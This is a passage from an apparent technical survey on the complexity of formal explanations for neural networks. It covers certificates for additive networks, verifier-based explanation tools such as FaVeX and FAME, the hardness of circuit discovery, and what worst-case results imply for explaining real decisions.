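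If components may read three features each, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as the section on exact certificates showed. Components can now share a feature, and their losses no longer add up. Refaeli and colleagues illustrate this with three 0/1 features, the input (1,0,1), and two components, one reading features 1 and 2 and the other reading features 2 and 3. Suppose we hold features 1 and 3:

| Value of feature 2 | First component | Second component | Total |
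|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The total is positive in both cases, so {1,3} is a certificate. But each component on its own can fall to −2. Adding the separate worst cases gives −4, which wrongly suggests that the output could change.

Refaeli and colleagues give two ways to make the losses additive again. The first is to keep the pessimistic calculation and use a stricter definition of an explanation. A set is strongly sufficient if it preserves the output even when the free features can take different values in each component. Every such set is a certificate, but not every certificate is strongly sufficient. In the example, {1,3} is not strongly sufficient, so every strongly sufficient set must contain feature 2.

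To find a smallest strongly sufficient set, the algorithm uses a verifier to compute lower and upper bounds on the loss for each component and each subset of its features that might be free. It then solves two integer programs (optimization problems with whole-number variables), one using the lower bounds and the other using the upper bounds. If both give the same size, the algorithm stops and returns that answer. Otherwise it tightens the bounds and repeats, for at most a linear number of rounds.

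By "tractable", Refaeli and colleagues mean that this problem can be solved with a linear number of calls to an NP oracle, not that it can be solved in polynomial time. The problem remains NP-hard even if each component depends on only two 0/1 features. The vertex cover classifier shows this. It has one component for each edge, which outputs −1 if both endpoints are 0, and 0 otherwise. At the all-ones input, the strongly sufficient sets are exactly the vertex covers.

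The second way keeps the ordinary definition of a certificate but restricts the network. It repeatedly merges components that share features until no two groups overlap. In the example, this puts both components in one group with all three features. Freeing feature 2 leaves this group's total at 1, so the method correctly accepts {1,3}. If no group has more than a fixed number s of features, the same algorithm finds a minimum-size certificate, again with a linear number of oracle calls.

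For 0/1 features, this restriction gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The algorithm tries all 2ˢ choices of free features in each group and records the smallest loss for each number of free features. It then combines the groups one at a time to find the most features that can be free without the total loss exceeding the margin. With s = 1, this is the method for perceptrons.

This restriction is stronger than a limit on how many features each component reads. For example, if the components read features 1 and 2, features 2 and 3, and so on up to feature n, each component reads only two features, but merging puts all n features into a single group.

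Refaeli and colleagues show that the restricted networks also allow a search for the fewest changes that flip the output. Strong sufficiency does not help with this task, because two components can take different values for the same feature. Those values then do not describe any actual input, so they do not show that changing the input would flip the output.

### When one quantity is small

Parameterized complexity studies how running time depends on a quantity k, such as the number of trees in an ensemble. Finding a vertex cover of k nodes takes time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the graph, which is manageable for small k even if the graph is huge. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in time of this form, meaning some function of k times a fixed power of the input length. All known algorithms for finding a clique of k nodes have k in the exponent of the graph's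 size. Theorists expect this to be unavoidable for the clique problem and for all problems at least as hard, which they call W[1]-hard.

For k voting trees with m leaves each, an algorithm can try all mᵏ ways of choosing one leaf from each tree. The chosen leaves either contradict each other or determine the vote for a block of inputs. This is enough to check certificates, find the fewest changes and count completions. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, but 100 trees with 8 leaves each give about 10⁹⁰. Bassan and colleagues, partly drawing on work by Ordyniak and others, show that these tasks are W[1]-hard or hard for the corresponding classes, so k probably has to stay in the exponent. They conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones. Making the trees small does not help if their number can grow, because a small tree can represent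 one term of a DNF formula, and a vote among many such trees can represent the whole formula.

Checking a certificate is already coNP-complete with two perceptrons. One can output 1 if a weighted sum is at least t, and the other if the same sum is at most t. Both then output 1 only if the sum is exactly t, and deciding whether some selection of given numbers adds up to exactly t is the NP-complete subset sum problem. With five perceptrons, finding a minimum-size certificate is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

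For nearest-neighbour models that take a vote among the k closest examples, *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) proves that finding the nearest input with a different output is W[1]-hard in k.

Barceló and colleagues use a similar theory to compare shallow and deep ReLU networks. Ordinary complexity classes cannot separate them, because the hardness proofs already work for a small, fixed number of layers. The problem is to find a small set of input changes that flips the output, and the parameter is the number of changes allowed. The classes form a hierarchy, W(Maj)[1], W(Maj)[2] and so on, defined by majority-gate circuits of increasing depth. If the number of digits in each weight is limited, the problem for networks with 3t + 3 layers is hard for level t and belongs to level 3t + 7. It therefore belongs to level 10 when there are 6 layers and is hard for level 11 when there are 36.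 If the levels are all different, the problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. The bounds are too far apart to separate 6 layers from 12.

When the search is limited to changing very few features, a network's depth hardly matters in practice. A network with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs of features, and trying them all takes one run of the network per pair, regardless of the number of layers.

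## What have programs achieved on trained networks?

Programs can now prove explanations correct for trained networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but nearly all of these proofs cover only small changes to the features outside the explanation. The programs usually search by greedy deletion. In 2019 Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied this method to small neural networks and used general-purpose solvers to check each set of features. Some of these solvers used mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which handles linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Most later programs use specialised neural network verifiers.

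### How a verifier checks a set

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a small network that has three features between 0 and 1. At the input (0,1,1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network predicts class 2. To check the set {2,3}, the verifier holds these two features at 1, lets feature 1 range from 0 to 1, and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. A hidden unit that computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, for example, must lie between 3 and 5. At the output, class 1 scores between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 therefore scores higher whatever the value of feature 1, so {2,3} is a certificate.

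If the ranges overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the calculation may combine values that never occur together. A complete verifier then splits the problem, for instance into one case where a particular ReLU is active and one where it is not, and bounds each case separately. Every split can double the work, so programs set a time limit. When a check times out, greedy deletion keeps the feature. The final set is still a valid explanation, but it may contain unnecessary features.

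### Small changes only

A distance-restricted certificate only has to preserve the decision while each free feature stays within a given radius of its value in x. This makes checking easier, because narrow input ranges lead to narrow output ranges, but it also weakens what the certificate guarantees. If such a certificate for a loan refusal leaves income free, it shows that a slightly higher income would not have helped, but twice the income might have.

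If a network's decision is stable near x, even the empty set counts as an explanation. In their study of additive networks, Refaeli and colleagues let continuous measurements vary by a tenth of a standard deviation. For one group of breast cancer classifications, the smallest explanations averaged 0.5 of the 30 features, so at least half of these explanations were empty. An empty explanation shows that the classification is stable, but not what it is based on.

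The size of an explanation also depends heavily on the radius. For a network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues found that the average explanation grew from 59 of 784 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a radius of 0.01 corresponds to about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For CIFAR-10 photographs, they used a radius of 0.001, or about a quarter of a step, which is too small a change for such a file to represent.

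For 61 heart disease patients, Refaeli and colleagues also let the continuous features vary over their whole range in the training data. Their method's average explanation grew from 3.8 to 8.0 of the 13 features, and its average time rose from 131 to 303 seconds. The program still finished for 60 of the 61 patients.

### Making the checks cheaper

Bassan and colleagues speed up greedy deletion by first checking each set on a smaller network. They merge hidden units that behave similarly and widen the ranges to allow for the lost detail. In a simplified version of their example, merging all three hidden units gives ranges of 12–28 and 31–59 when features 2 and 3 are held. These don't overlap, so the smaller network is enough to confirm that {2, 3} is a certificate. With only feature 3 held, the ranges are 4–28 and 17–59, which do overlap. The program then undoes part of the merging, which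 narrows the ranges to 8–22 and 37–55 and proves that {3} is also a certificate.

In the experiments, the program starts with 10% of the network's units and adds another 10% whenever a check is inconclusive. The MNIST network has 1,400 hidden units, and the CIFAR-10 network has about four million weights. The table compares the method with ordinary greedy deletion, which reaches the same explanation if both finish.

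| Images | Pixels | Radius | Time limit | Explanation at time limit, greedy / merging | Average time to finish, greedy / merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 0.01 | 100 s | 409 / 204 pixels | 208 / 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,024 | 0.001 | 1,000 s | 449 / 308 pixels | 1,838 / 1,181 s |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 1,024 | 0.01 | 10,000 s | 502 / 231 pixels | 23,504 / 10,235 s |

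Even with merging, explaining a single traffic sign takes almost three hours. The order in which the program tries to delete pixels also affects the size of the explanation. For MNIST, explanations averaged 153 pixels when the program started with the pixels that affect the output least, compared with 231 when it took the pixels in their original order.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing an order by freeing many features at once. Two features may each be safe to free alone but not together, so the program checks the group as a whole. It uses a linear bound on how much each rival class's score can gain on the winning class's score. The bound assigns every feature a worst-case contribution, much as in a perceptron. A group of features is safe to free if its total contribution stays within the margin for every rival class. Finding the largest such group is a knapsack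 problem with one limit per rival.

Boumazouza and colleagues report the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on CIFAR-10. The explanations are minimal only with respect to the bounds. If another feature were freed, the bounds would no longer guarantee the same answer, but the network might still give it.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) presents FaVeX, a program that handles time-outs differently. In its example, an MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLUs and a radius of 0.25, ordinary greedy deletion kept a large part of the image of one digit because so many checks timed out. FaVeX separates the pixels for which the verifier found a counterexample from those for which it ran out of time. It lets the undecided pixels vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

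The pixels with counterexamples cover only a small part of the digit and suggest how it could turn into another one. But they are not a certificate by themselves, because the proof also requires holding the undecided pixels fixed. For this digit, the new method freed only four more pixels than the old one.

### Minimum-size explanations for additive networks

None of these programs guarantees a minimum-size explanation, but a method by Refaeli and colleagues does for additive networks whose interacting features form small groups. They trained such networks, with components that each take one or two features, on nine public datasets with 8 to 30 features. They then explained every input in the test sets, which contained 61 to 9,769 inputs each. The table compares their method with greedy deletion in a fixed order.

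| Dataset | Features | Average size, minimum / greedy | Average time, minimum / greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | 1.3 / 1.4 | 50 / 10 s |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.7 / 0.9 | 69 / 79 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.5 / 0.7 | 46 / 172 s |
| Bike sharing | 12 | 2.8 / 3.5 | 243 / 582 s |
| Heart disease | 13 | 2.5 / 3.2 | 183 / 921 s |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 13 | 2.6 / 4.1 | 40 / 1,334 s |
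| Adult (income) | 14 | 2.7 / 3.6 | 867 / 1,070 s |
| German credit | 20 | 6.3 / 13.3 | 216 / 3,064 s |
| HELOC (home loans) | 22 | 4.6 / 12.1 | 710 / 2,991 s |

The difference in size is largest on the two credit datasets at the bottom, but greedy deletion's average times there are close to the one-hour limit, so many of its sets are probably unfinished. On the three datasets at the top, where greedy deletion was fast, its explanations were on average at most a quarter of a feature longer than the minimum. These explanations were very short, so the comparison is weak evidence about harder cases.

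Refaeli and colleagues also trained networks with a component for every pair of features. For these networks, their method looks for the smallest strongly sufficient set, which must preserve the decision even if a free feature takes different values in different components. The method was the fastest on eight of the nine datasets but gave the shortest explanations on only four. Greedy deletion timed out on 196 of the 200 German credit applicants. On the Adult data, their method finished for 9,665 of 9,769 people, with a median time of 18 seconds. VeriX+, a faster variant of greedy deletion that can free whole blocks of features in one check, finished for 7,562, with a median of 332 seconds. The two methods' explanations were almost the same size on average.

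For one patient whom the model classified as free of heart disease, the method returned five features: the type of chest pain, the resting ECG, angina during exercise, the slope of one part of the ECG, and thalassemia status. Greedy deletion returned eight. Refaeli and colleagues write that no explanation with four or fewer features exists, but their method proves this only for strongly sufficient sets, so an ordinary certificate could be smaller. On the diabetes data, where a brute-force search finished for every patient, ordinary certificates averaged 0.62 features and strongly sufficient ones averaged 0.82.

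Brute force soon becomes too slow, finishing for only 14 of the 61 heart disease patients and none of the German credit applicants. The new method can also be too slow, even with few features. When Refaeli and colleagues let each component read up to four of the bike-sharing model's 12 features, the program produced an explanation within an hour for only 32% of inputs.

An ordinary network can sometimes be replaced by an additive one. Refaeli and colleagues tried this on two datasets. They detected the most important interactions between features in a trained network and built an additive network from them. The resulting groups had at most four features each, and the program explained every test input, taking about a minute per input on average. Accuracy fell from 75% to 73% for diabetes and from 87% to 84% for heart disease. The explanations apply to the new network's decisions, which may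 differ from the original's.

### Networks that output their own explanations

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training a network to produce an explanation along with each decision. The network gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network processes each input a second time with the features outside the explanation changed. It is penalised for changing its decision and for choosing many features.

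For images, the changes come from an attack that moves the free pixels in ten small steps in the direction that most damages the prediction, while keeping each pixel within 0.12 of its original value. The table shows the results on test images.

| Images | Network | Size of explanation | Explanations that survive the attack | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | two hidden layers | 1.4% of pixels | 99.3% | +0.15 points |
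| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 points |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 points |

Producing an explanation takes a fraction of a millisecond, but training takes longer. For ImageNet, it took 80 hours instead of 21.

Surviving an attack is not a proof, because a different attack might succeed. Bassan, Eliav and Gur did not test the explanations with a verifier, so the share that would pass is unknown. Anchors, which chooses features by sampling, has been tested both ways. In Bassan, Eliav and Gur's experiments, 97.5% of its MNIST explanations survived the attack. In the experiments with merged networks, only 25% of its MNIST explanations passed a verifier, even though the radius was smaller (0.01 instead of 0.12). For CIFAR-10, the figures were 86% and 3%. However, the two sets of experiments used different networks, and a failed verification may mean only that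 the verifier reached no conclusion.

Some decisions may also have stayed the same for reasons that have little to do with the chosen pixels. Because so few pixels are held fixed, the training closely resembles adversarial training, a standard way to make a network's decisions robust to small changes. When Bassan, Eliav and Gur turned all but the chosen pixels black in MNIST images, the decision stayed the same for only 12% of images. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network with random values from the whole pixel range. Its explanations covered half of the image and preserved the decision only 16% of the time.

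The method also works for text. One test used BERT-base, a language model from 2018, to classify film reviews by sentiment. When a placeholder replaced the tokens (words or parts of words) outside the explanation, explanations contained 29% of the tokens and preserved the decision in 98% of cases. When random tokens replaced them instead, explanations contained 50% of the tokens and preserved the decision in 96% of cases.

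### Simpler classifiers with a known error

Izza and colleagues calculate the error exactly over the full input space for some simpler classifiers, namely decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. Naive Bayes classifiers treat features as independent within each class, so the evidence from the features can be written as a sum of weights. The program counts the combinations of feature values that reach each possible total, as for perceptrons with small integer weights. They report that ε-error certificates for both kinds of classifier are short and easy to compute in practice. The search is greedy, so the certificates are only locally minimal.

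### How far this is from current language models

The methods give up different guarantees, and the largest networks come with the weakest ones.

| Method | Largest case described above | Guarantees given up |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy deletion with merged units | about 4 million weights | minimum size, full input space |
| Freeing features in groups | ResNet on CIFAR-10 | minimum size, full input space |
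| FaVeX | about 230,000 ReLUs | minimum size, full input space |
| Additive networks with small groups | 30 features | usually the full input space |
| Self-explaining networks | ResNet-50 and BERT-base | minimum size, zero error, usually the full input space |
| Trees and naive Bayes with error allowed | small tabular models | minimum size, zero error |

Even GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, is far larger than any of the verified networks. It has 96 layers with 49,152 nonlinear units each, or about 4.7 million units per token. A 1,000-token prompt involves about 4.7 billion units, about 20,000 times the 230,000 ReLUs in the FaVeX example. Greedy deletion would need up to 1,000 checks of a network this size to explain one output. Refaeli and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art networks.

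Small changes are also harder to interpret for text, since one word cannot turn gradually into another. Bassan and colleagues tested their merging method on a small classifier of medical questions, the only language task in the annual competition for network verifiers. The program took 0.66 seconds on average and returned about seven features. These features are coordinates, not words, in the list of numbers that represents the whole sentence.

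## Does the hardness extend to explanations of a network's inner parts?

A certificate consists of input features, but an explanation can also consist of parts of the network, such as neurons, attention heads (the components that move information between words in a language model) or the connections between them. Researchers choose a behaviour and look for a small set of parts that still produces it when the rest of the network is switched off. Interpretability researchers call this subnetwork a circuit, though it is not a Boolean circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) discusses an example in which the behaviour is completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary".

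The ReLU network for the running example Φ = (x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₃ has three hidden units. One inner unit computes x₁ AND x₂, the other computes NOT x₃, and an outer unit combines their values. The network outputs 1 minus the outer unit's value. Switching a unit off means setting its value to 0.

| Hidden units kept | What the network then computes | Output at (1,1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| none | always 1 | 1 |
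| outer | always 0 | 0 |
| outer, x₁ AND x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ | 1 |
| outer, NOT x₃ | NOT x₃ | 1 |
| all three | Φ | 1 |

The smallest subnetwork that reproduces the decision at (1,1,0) is empty, so it explains nothing. Reproducing the network's decisions on all eight inputs takes all three units. The table also shows that adding a unit to a subnetwork that reproduces the decision can make it stop doing so, whereas an exact certificate remains valid when features are added.

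### One input or all inputs

Finding a smallest subnetwork that always agrees with the network f can be posed as a yes-or-no question: is there a set C of at most k units such that, for all inputs x, the network with only C switched on outputs f(x)? This has the same "there is, for all" form as the question about minimum-size certificates. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that the subnetwork problem is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

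The proof starts from a DNF formula that is always true and asks whether k of its terms can be chosen so that their OR is still always true. For x₁ OR NOT x₁ OR x₂ and k = 2, the answer is yes, because the first two terms are enough. The connection is easiest to see in a network that has one hidden unit for each term and outputs 1 whenever any of these units is active. If the input and output units always stay on, choosing hidden units is the same as choosing terms.

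Finding a smallest subnetwork that reproduces the network's output for one given input is NP-complete as a decision problem. It is in NP because a single run is enough to check a proposed subnetwork. For input features in ReLU networks, finding a smallest set that works for all inputs is easier than finding one for a single input, because only one subset-minimal set of features determines every output. But a network can contain many different subnetworks that all reproduce its behaviour, so finding the smallest still requires a search.

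Adolfi and colleagues prove the NP-hardness by a reduction from the problem of finding a clique of k nodes in a graph. They turn the graph into a network with four layers:

- an input unit, which has the value 1;
- a unit for each node, which passes the 1 on;
- a unit for each link, which outputs 1 if the units for both of its ends do;
- an output unit, which outputs 1 if at least k(k−1)/2 link units are active, the number of links in a clique of k nodes.

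The problem is to decide whether some subnetwork with at most k + k(k−1)/2 + 2 units still outputs 1. Such a subnetwork needs k(k−1)/2 link units and the node units at their ends. Fewer than k nodes cannot have that many links among them, so the subnetwork fits within the limit exactly when the links form a clique on k nodes.

When k = 3, the subnetwork can have at most eight units. A triangle with a fourth node attached to one corner gives a network of ten units, and switching off the fourth node and its link leaves eight. A square also has four nodes and four links, but any three of its links touch all four nodes, so its smallest subnetwork has nine units.

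### Other questions about units

Researchers also try to find out what a unit does by removing it or changing its value. Adolfi and colleagues analyse several questions of this kind. The table gives the complexity of each question for a given input, or for given lists of inputs if the question involves them.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Ablation: what is the smallest set of units whose removal changes the output? | NP-hard |
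| Clamping: what is the smallest set that changes the output when held at a chosen value? | NP-hard |
| Patching: what is the smallest set that preserves an input's output when all other units take their values from other inputs? | NP-hard |
| Necessity: what is the smallest set that shares a unit with every sufficient subnetwork? | NP-hard |
| Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any k units from a given set? | coNP-complete |
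| Gnostic neurons: which units respond strongly to every input on one list and weakly to every input on another? | P |

The clique network also shows why ablation is hard. Suppose one active link unit is enough to make the output 1, and the input and output units cannot be removed. Then changing the output requires disabling every link unit. Removing a node unit disables all the links at that node, so the smallest ablation is a smallest vertex cover. Gnostic neurons, by contrast, are easy to find because one can run the network on both lists and check each unit separately.

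### Limits that help and limits that do not

As with input features, the search remains hard for shallow networks, since the clique network has only four layers, with one input unit and one output unit. It also remains hard when looking only for very small subnetworks. The permitted size in the reduction depends only on k, so the problem is W[1]-hard in subnetwork size.

Adolfi and colleagues show that the problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable if both the depth and the width of the network are limited. But together these limits also cap the number of units, so an algorithm can try every subnetwork. The number of subnetworks still grows quickly, from about a million for five layers of four units to about 10³⁰ for ten layers of ten units.

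Approximation is hard too, though the results for sufficient subnetworks are weaker than those for certificates. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a sufficient subnetwork arbitrarily close to the smallest size, but one might still guarantee, for example, at most twice that size. For patching and necessity, Adolfi and colleagues rule out polynomial-time approximation within any constant factor.

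They also propose an easier goal, a quasi-minimal subnetwork, which reproduces the output and contains at least one unit whose removal would change it. To find one, we can put the units in any order and imagine switching them off one at a time. The whole network gives the right output. If the empty network does not, at least one step must change the output from right to wrong, and binary search can find such a step. For a single input, a network with 4.7 million units (the number of nonlinear units per token in GPT-3) needs about 23 runs. But only one unit is guaranteed to be necessary, and all the others may be superfluous.

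*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates how far this is from the minimum size with a toy network of six parts, whose values are x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. The XOR of all six is x₂.

| Parts kept | What can still go |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | parts 2 and 3 together, or 4 and 5 together; part 1 alone cannot go |
| 1, 2, 3 | no single part, but parts 2 and 3 together |
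| 2, 4 | nothing, although a smaller subnetwork exists |
| 1 | nothing; this is the minimum size |

The first row is quasi-minimal, the second locally minimal and the third subset-minimal.

### Subnetworks with proofs

Hadad and colleagues use a neural network verifier to find subnetworks that provably agree with the whole network over a continuous range of inputs. They place a copy of the candidate subnetwork next to the full network, feed both the same input, and use the verifier to check whether their output scores ever differ by more than a chosen tolerance. They go through the parts greedily, using this check to decide which ones to remove.

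The tests used image networks, including a ResNet for CIFAR-10. The parts were single neurons for MNIST digits and, for the other datasets, convolutional filters, which detect small visual patterns. The table compares the results with those of the same search when it checks only sampled inputs.

| Dataset | Average size, sampled / proved | Sampled subnetworks that pass the proof | Average time with proof |
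|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 / 19.2 filters | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 / 15.8 neurons | 19.2% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 / 29.6 filters | 27.6% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 / 6.8 filters | 9.5% | 180 s |

The sampled search took less than a third of a second on average, so adding proofs made the search thousands of times slower. The proved subnetworks were only 2% to 26% larger than the sampled ones. In these networks, subnetworks that withstand small input changes are not much larger than ones that fail, but sampling usually does not find them. As with the certificates for trained networks, the proofs cover only small neighbourhoods of the chosen inputs.

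A second guarantee concerns the parts that are switched off. Setting them to 0 is arbitrary, and the network may never produce such values. Hadad and colleagues therefore require the subnetwork to keep its output when the other parts take any values they could have on a nearby input. Between 33% and 63% of the subnetworks found with zeros or average values met this requirement. The proved subnetworks were about the same size, and for MNIST they were smaller (17.0 neurons, against 19.2 and 20.0 for the other two methods). Searches took between 3 minutes (TaxiNet) and 90 minutes (CIFAR-10) on average.

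A subnetwork proven to agree with the full network is not necessarily minimal. Hadad and colleagues give a network that computes ϱ(x) − ϱ(x) + x for x between 0 and 1. Removing any single term changes the result, so greedy deletion keeps all three, although the first or last alone would be enough.

Greedy deletion provably finds a subset-minimal subnetwork if it requires both guarantees at once and if the parts' values from two different inputs can always be combined into a state that the network reaches on some input. Taken literally, the second condition fails whenever a later layer responds to an earlier one, because the earlier layer's values determine the later layer's.

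A stricter test avoids this problem by letting each switched-off part vary independently over the range that layer-by-layer bounds allow. Switching a part back on gives it a value the test already covered, so a subnetwork that passes still passes when parts are added. But some subnetworks fail because of combinations of values that never occur, as with strong sufficiency in additive networks.

If adding parts to a working subnetwork never breaks it, one can also compute a lower bound on the size of the smallest working subnetwork. When switching off a set of parts breaks the full network's behaviour, every working subnetwork must contain at least one part from that set. Hadad and colleagues collect such sets of up to three parts and use a solver to find the smallest selection that includes at least one part from each set. No working subnetwork can be smaller than this selection. Greedy deletion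 reached exactly this size in some runs, and in some runs the selection itself passed both proofs, which makes it a minimum-size subnetwork if the monotonicity condition holds.

### What this means for heuristic discovery

Most methods for finding subnetworks in language models come with no such guarantees. ACDC, a widely cited method from 2023, prunes connections one at a time and tests the result on a dataset. The Σ₂ᵖ-completeness result does not apply to this task, because checking agreement on a dataset takes only one run per example. Finding the smallest subnetwork is still NP-hard, but a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the smallest one can run in polynomial time. The theorems do mean that a heuristic's result is no evidence against the existence of a much smaller subnetwork.

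Exhaustive search can be impractical even for very small networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained networks with two inputs and two hidden layers to compute logic gates, then counted the subnetworks that did so perfectly. There were so many candidates that it tested only those that left out more than 30% of the network's components. Sun and Toneva cite it for the finding that one subnetwork can fit several algorithms and that one algorithm can fit several subnetworks. Finding a smallest subnetwork would therefore not by itself establish how a network produces a behaviour.

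Heuristics are also unstable, because exchanging a few examples for equivalent ones can change the subnetwork they return. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running any discovery method many times, each time on a random part of the dataset, and keeping the components that more than a share τ of the runs select. If each run drops each example with probability 0.9 and τ is 0.95, a component that is kept will, with high confidence, still be selected by a majority of the runs after any five changes to the dataset.

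Anani and colleagues state the stronger guarantee that the component would pass again, but this does not follow. Suppose a method always selects a component unless one particular example is present. Adding that example lowers the component's share from 100% to 90%, which is below τ.

Because this approach needs no verifier, it works for larger networks, including GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small, it found subnetworks with up to 80% fewer connections than the underlying method did, with equal or better accuracy. The guarantee covers which components the method selects, but not whether they reproduce the network's behaviour on new inputs.

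Sun and Toneva suggest avoiding the search in large models by studying a small model that works the same way. To test whether two models work the same way, they compare the models' internal representations after altering parts that do not matter for the behaviour. On the task with John and Mary, the comparison indicated that a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters works like one with 160 million. But they chose which parts to alter using subnetworks that other researchers had already found, so this test did not avoid the search in the larger model.

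## What do worst-case results imply for explaining real decisions?

The hardness theorems are about whole classes of classifiers, but researchers also draw conclusions from them about the networks people use. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that practical guarantees for interpreting neural networks are infeasible as long as the networks can represent arbitrary logical functions. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) add that the exponential running time of formal methods makes any legal "right to explanation" unenforceable.

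These conclusions assume that trained networks resemble the networks in the proofs, that a good explanation is a small certificate, that the classifier's behavior on unrealistic inputs matters, and that a certificate much longer than the shortest one is useless. The theorems do not prove any of these assumptions.

### Constructed networks and trained networks

The networks in the hardness proofs are constructed from formulas rather than learned from data. Wäldchen and colleagues anticipate the objection that such networks are artificial. They reply that these networks can be built with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights, so limiting depth or weight size does not exclude the hard cases. They think tighter limits would go against the idea of neural networks. The remaining option is to base restrictions on the structure of the training data, but they consider that structure too poorly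 understood.

The reply shows that some ReLU networks are hard cases, but not that training produces them. Wäldchen (2023) cautions in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* that classification itself is NP-hard in the worst case, yet machine learning succeeds at it on real data.

The theorems are about programs that must work for every network, so they imply nothing about a single network. A network with n binary features has 2ⁿ inputs, so a finite table can list a smallest certificate for each one, and a program containing this table could look up the answer.

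Experiments on trained networks provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. A search that times out shows only that one program was too slow, and a search that succeeds on a small network may fail on a larger input. Refaeli and colleagues, for example, found minimum-size explanations for small additive networks, but those networks had at most 30 features, and so only about a billion subsets of features. The same method may fail on an image with thousands of pixels.

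A theorem about trained networks would need a mathematical description of what training produces. Barceló and colleagues suggest looking for parameters that better describe how hard a class of models is to explain in practice. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) call for average-case analysis. This analysis would require a probability distribution over networks, and random weights would be a poor model of trained weights.

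### Is a small certificate a good explanation?

Wäldchen and colleagues claim that any good explanation should contain a smallest ε-error certificate, because the recipient should be able to conclude that the decision would probably stay the same if the certificate's features were fixed. They do not claim that a small certificate fully explains a decision to a person.

This reason supports the weaker claim that an explanation must be an ε-error certificate, but not that it must contain a smallest one. In the running example, Φ = (x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₃ at (1,1,0), {1,2} is a correct explanation even though it does not contain the minimum-size certificate {3}. Containing an ε-error certificate is also not enough, because additional features can make the output less likely to stay the same.

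The smallest set can also depend heavily on the permitted error. Suppose a classifier with ten features outputs 1 if b and c are both 1, or if a is 1 and at least one of the other seven features is 0. At the input where all ten features are 1, fixing only a keeps the output at 1 with probability 0.994. The smallest set is therefore {a} for δ = 0.99, but {b, c} for δ = 0.999, which does not include a. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen.

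There is some evidence that people find such explanations useful. *Unifying Formal Explanations* cites experiments in which condition-like explanations helped people predict a model's decisions better than importance scores did. It also treats the preference for smaller explanations as an established principle.

Even if small certificates are good explanations, the difficulty of finding them does not measure how understandable a model is. Barceló and colleagues rank models by this difficulty but do not claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability, since most definitions refer to human judgement. A smallest certificate for the earlier perceptron with 1,000 features is easy to compute but has 251 features, which is too many for most readers. A certificate with three features may be easy to understand even when it is very hard to find.

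### Which inputs should count?

An exact certificate must also cover combinations of feature values that never occur in practice. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, give the example of a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. A set of pixels may determine the tree's output for every image of a 0 or a 1, yet fail as a certificate because filling in the remaining pixels with part of an image of a cat changes the output.

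Amir and colleagues therefore add a detector π, which outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for all others. A set S now only has to satisfy

f(y) = f(x) for every y that agrees with x on S and has π(y) = 1.

This condition rules out fewer sets, so the smallest explanation is never longer. But finding it is at least as hard as finding a smallest certificate for a model of the detector's type. To see why, let g be any function and x an input. Let f be a classifier that outputs 1 only on x, and let the detector accept x and every input where g differs from g(x). Any accepted input other than x changes the output of f. So S meets the condition exactly when no input that agrees with x on S changes the output of g, which means that S is a certificate for g.

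A simple classifier can therefore become hard to explain when its detector is a neural network:

| Classifier | Task | Without a detector | With a neural-network detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Minimum-size certificate | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Perceptron | Fewest changes that flip the output | P | NP-complete |
| Decision tree | Minimum-size certificate | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Decision tree | Fewest changes that flip the output | P | NP-complete |
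| Decision tree | Count completions | P | #P-complete |

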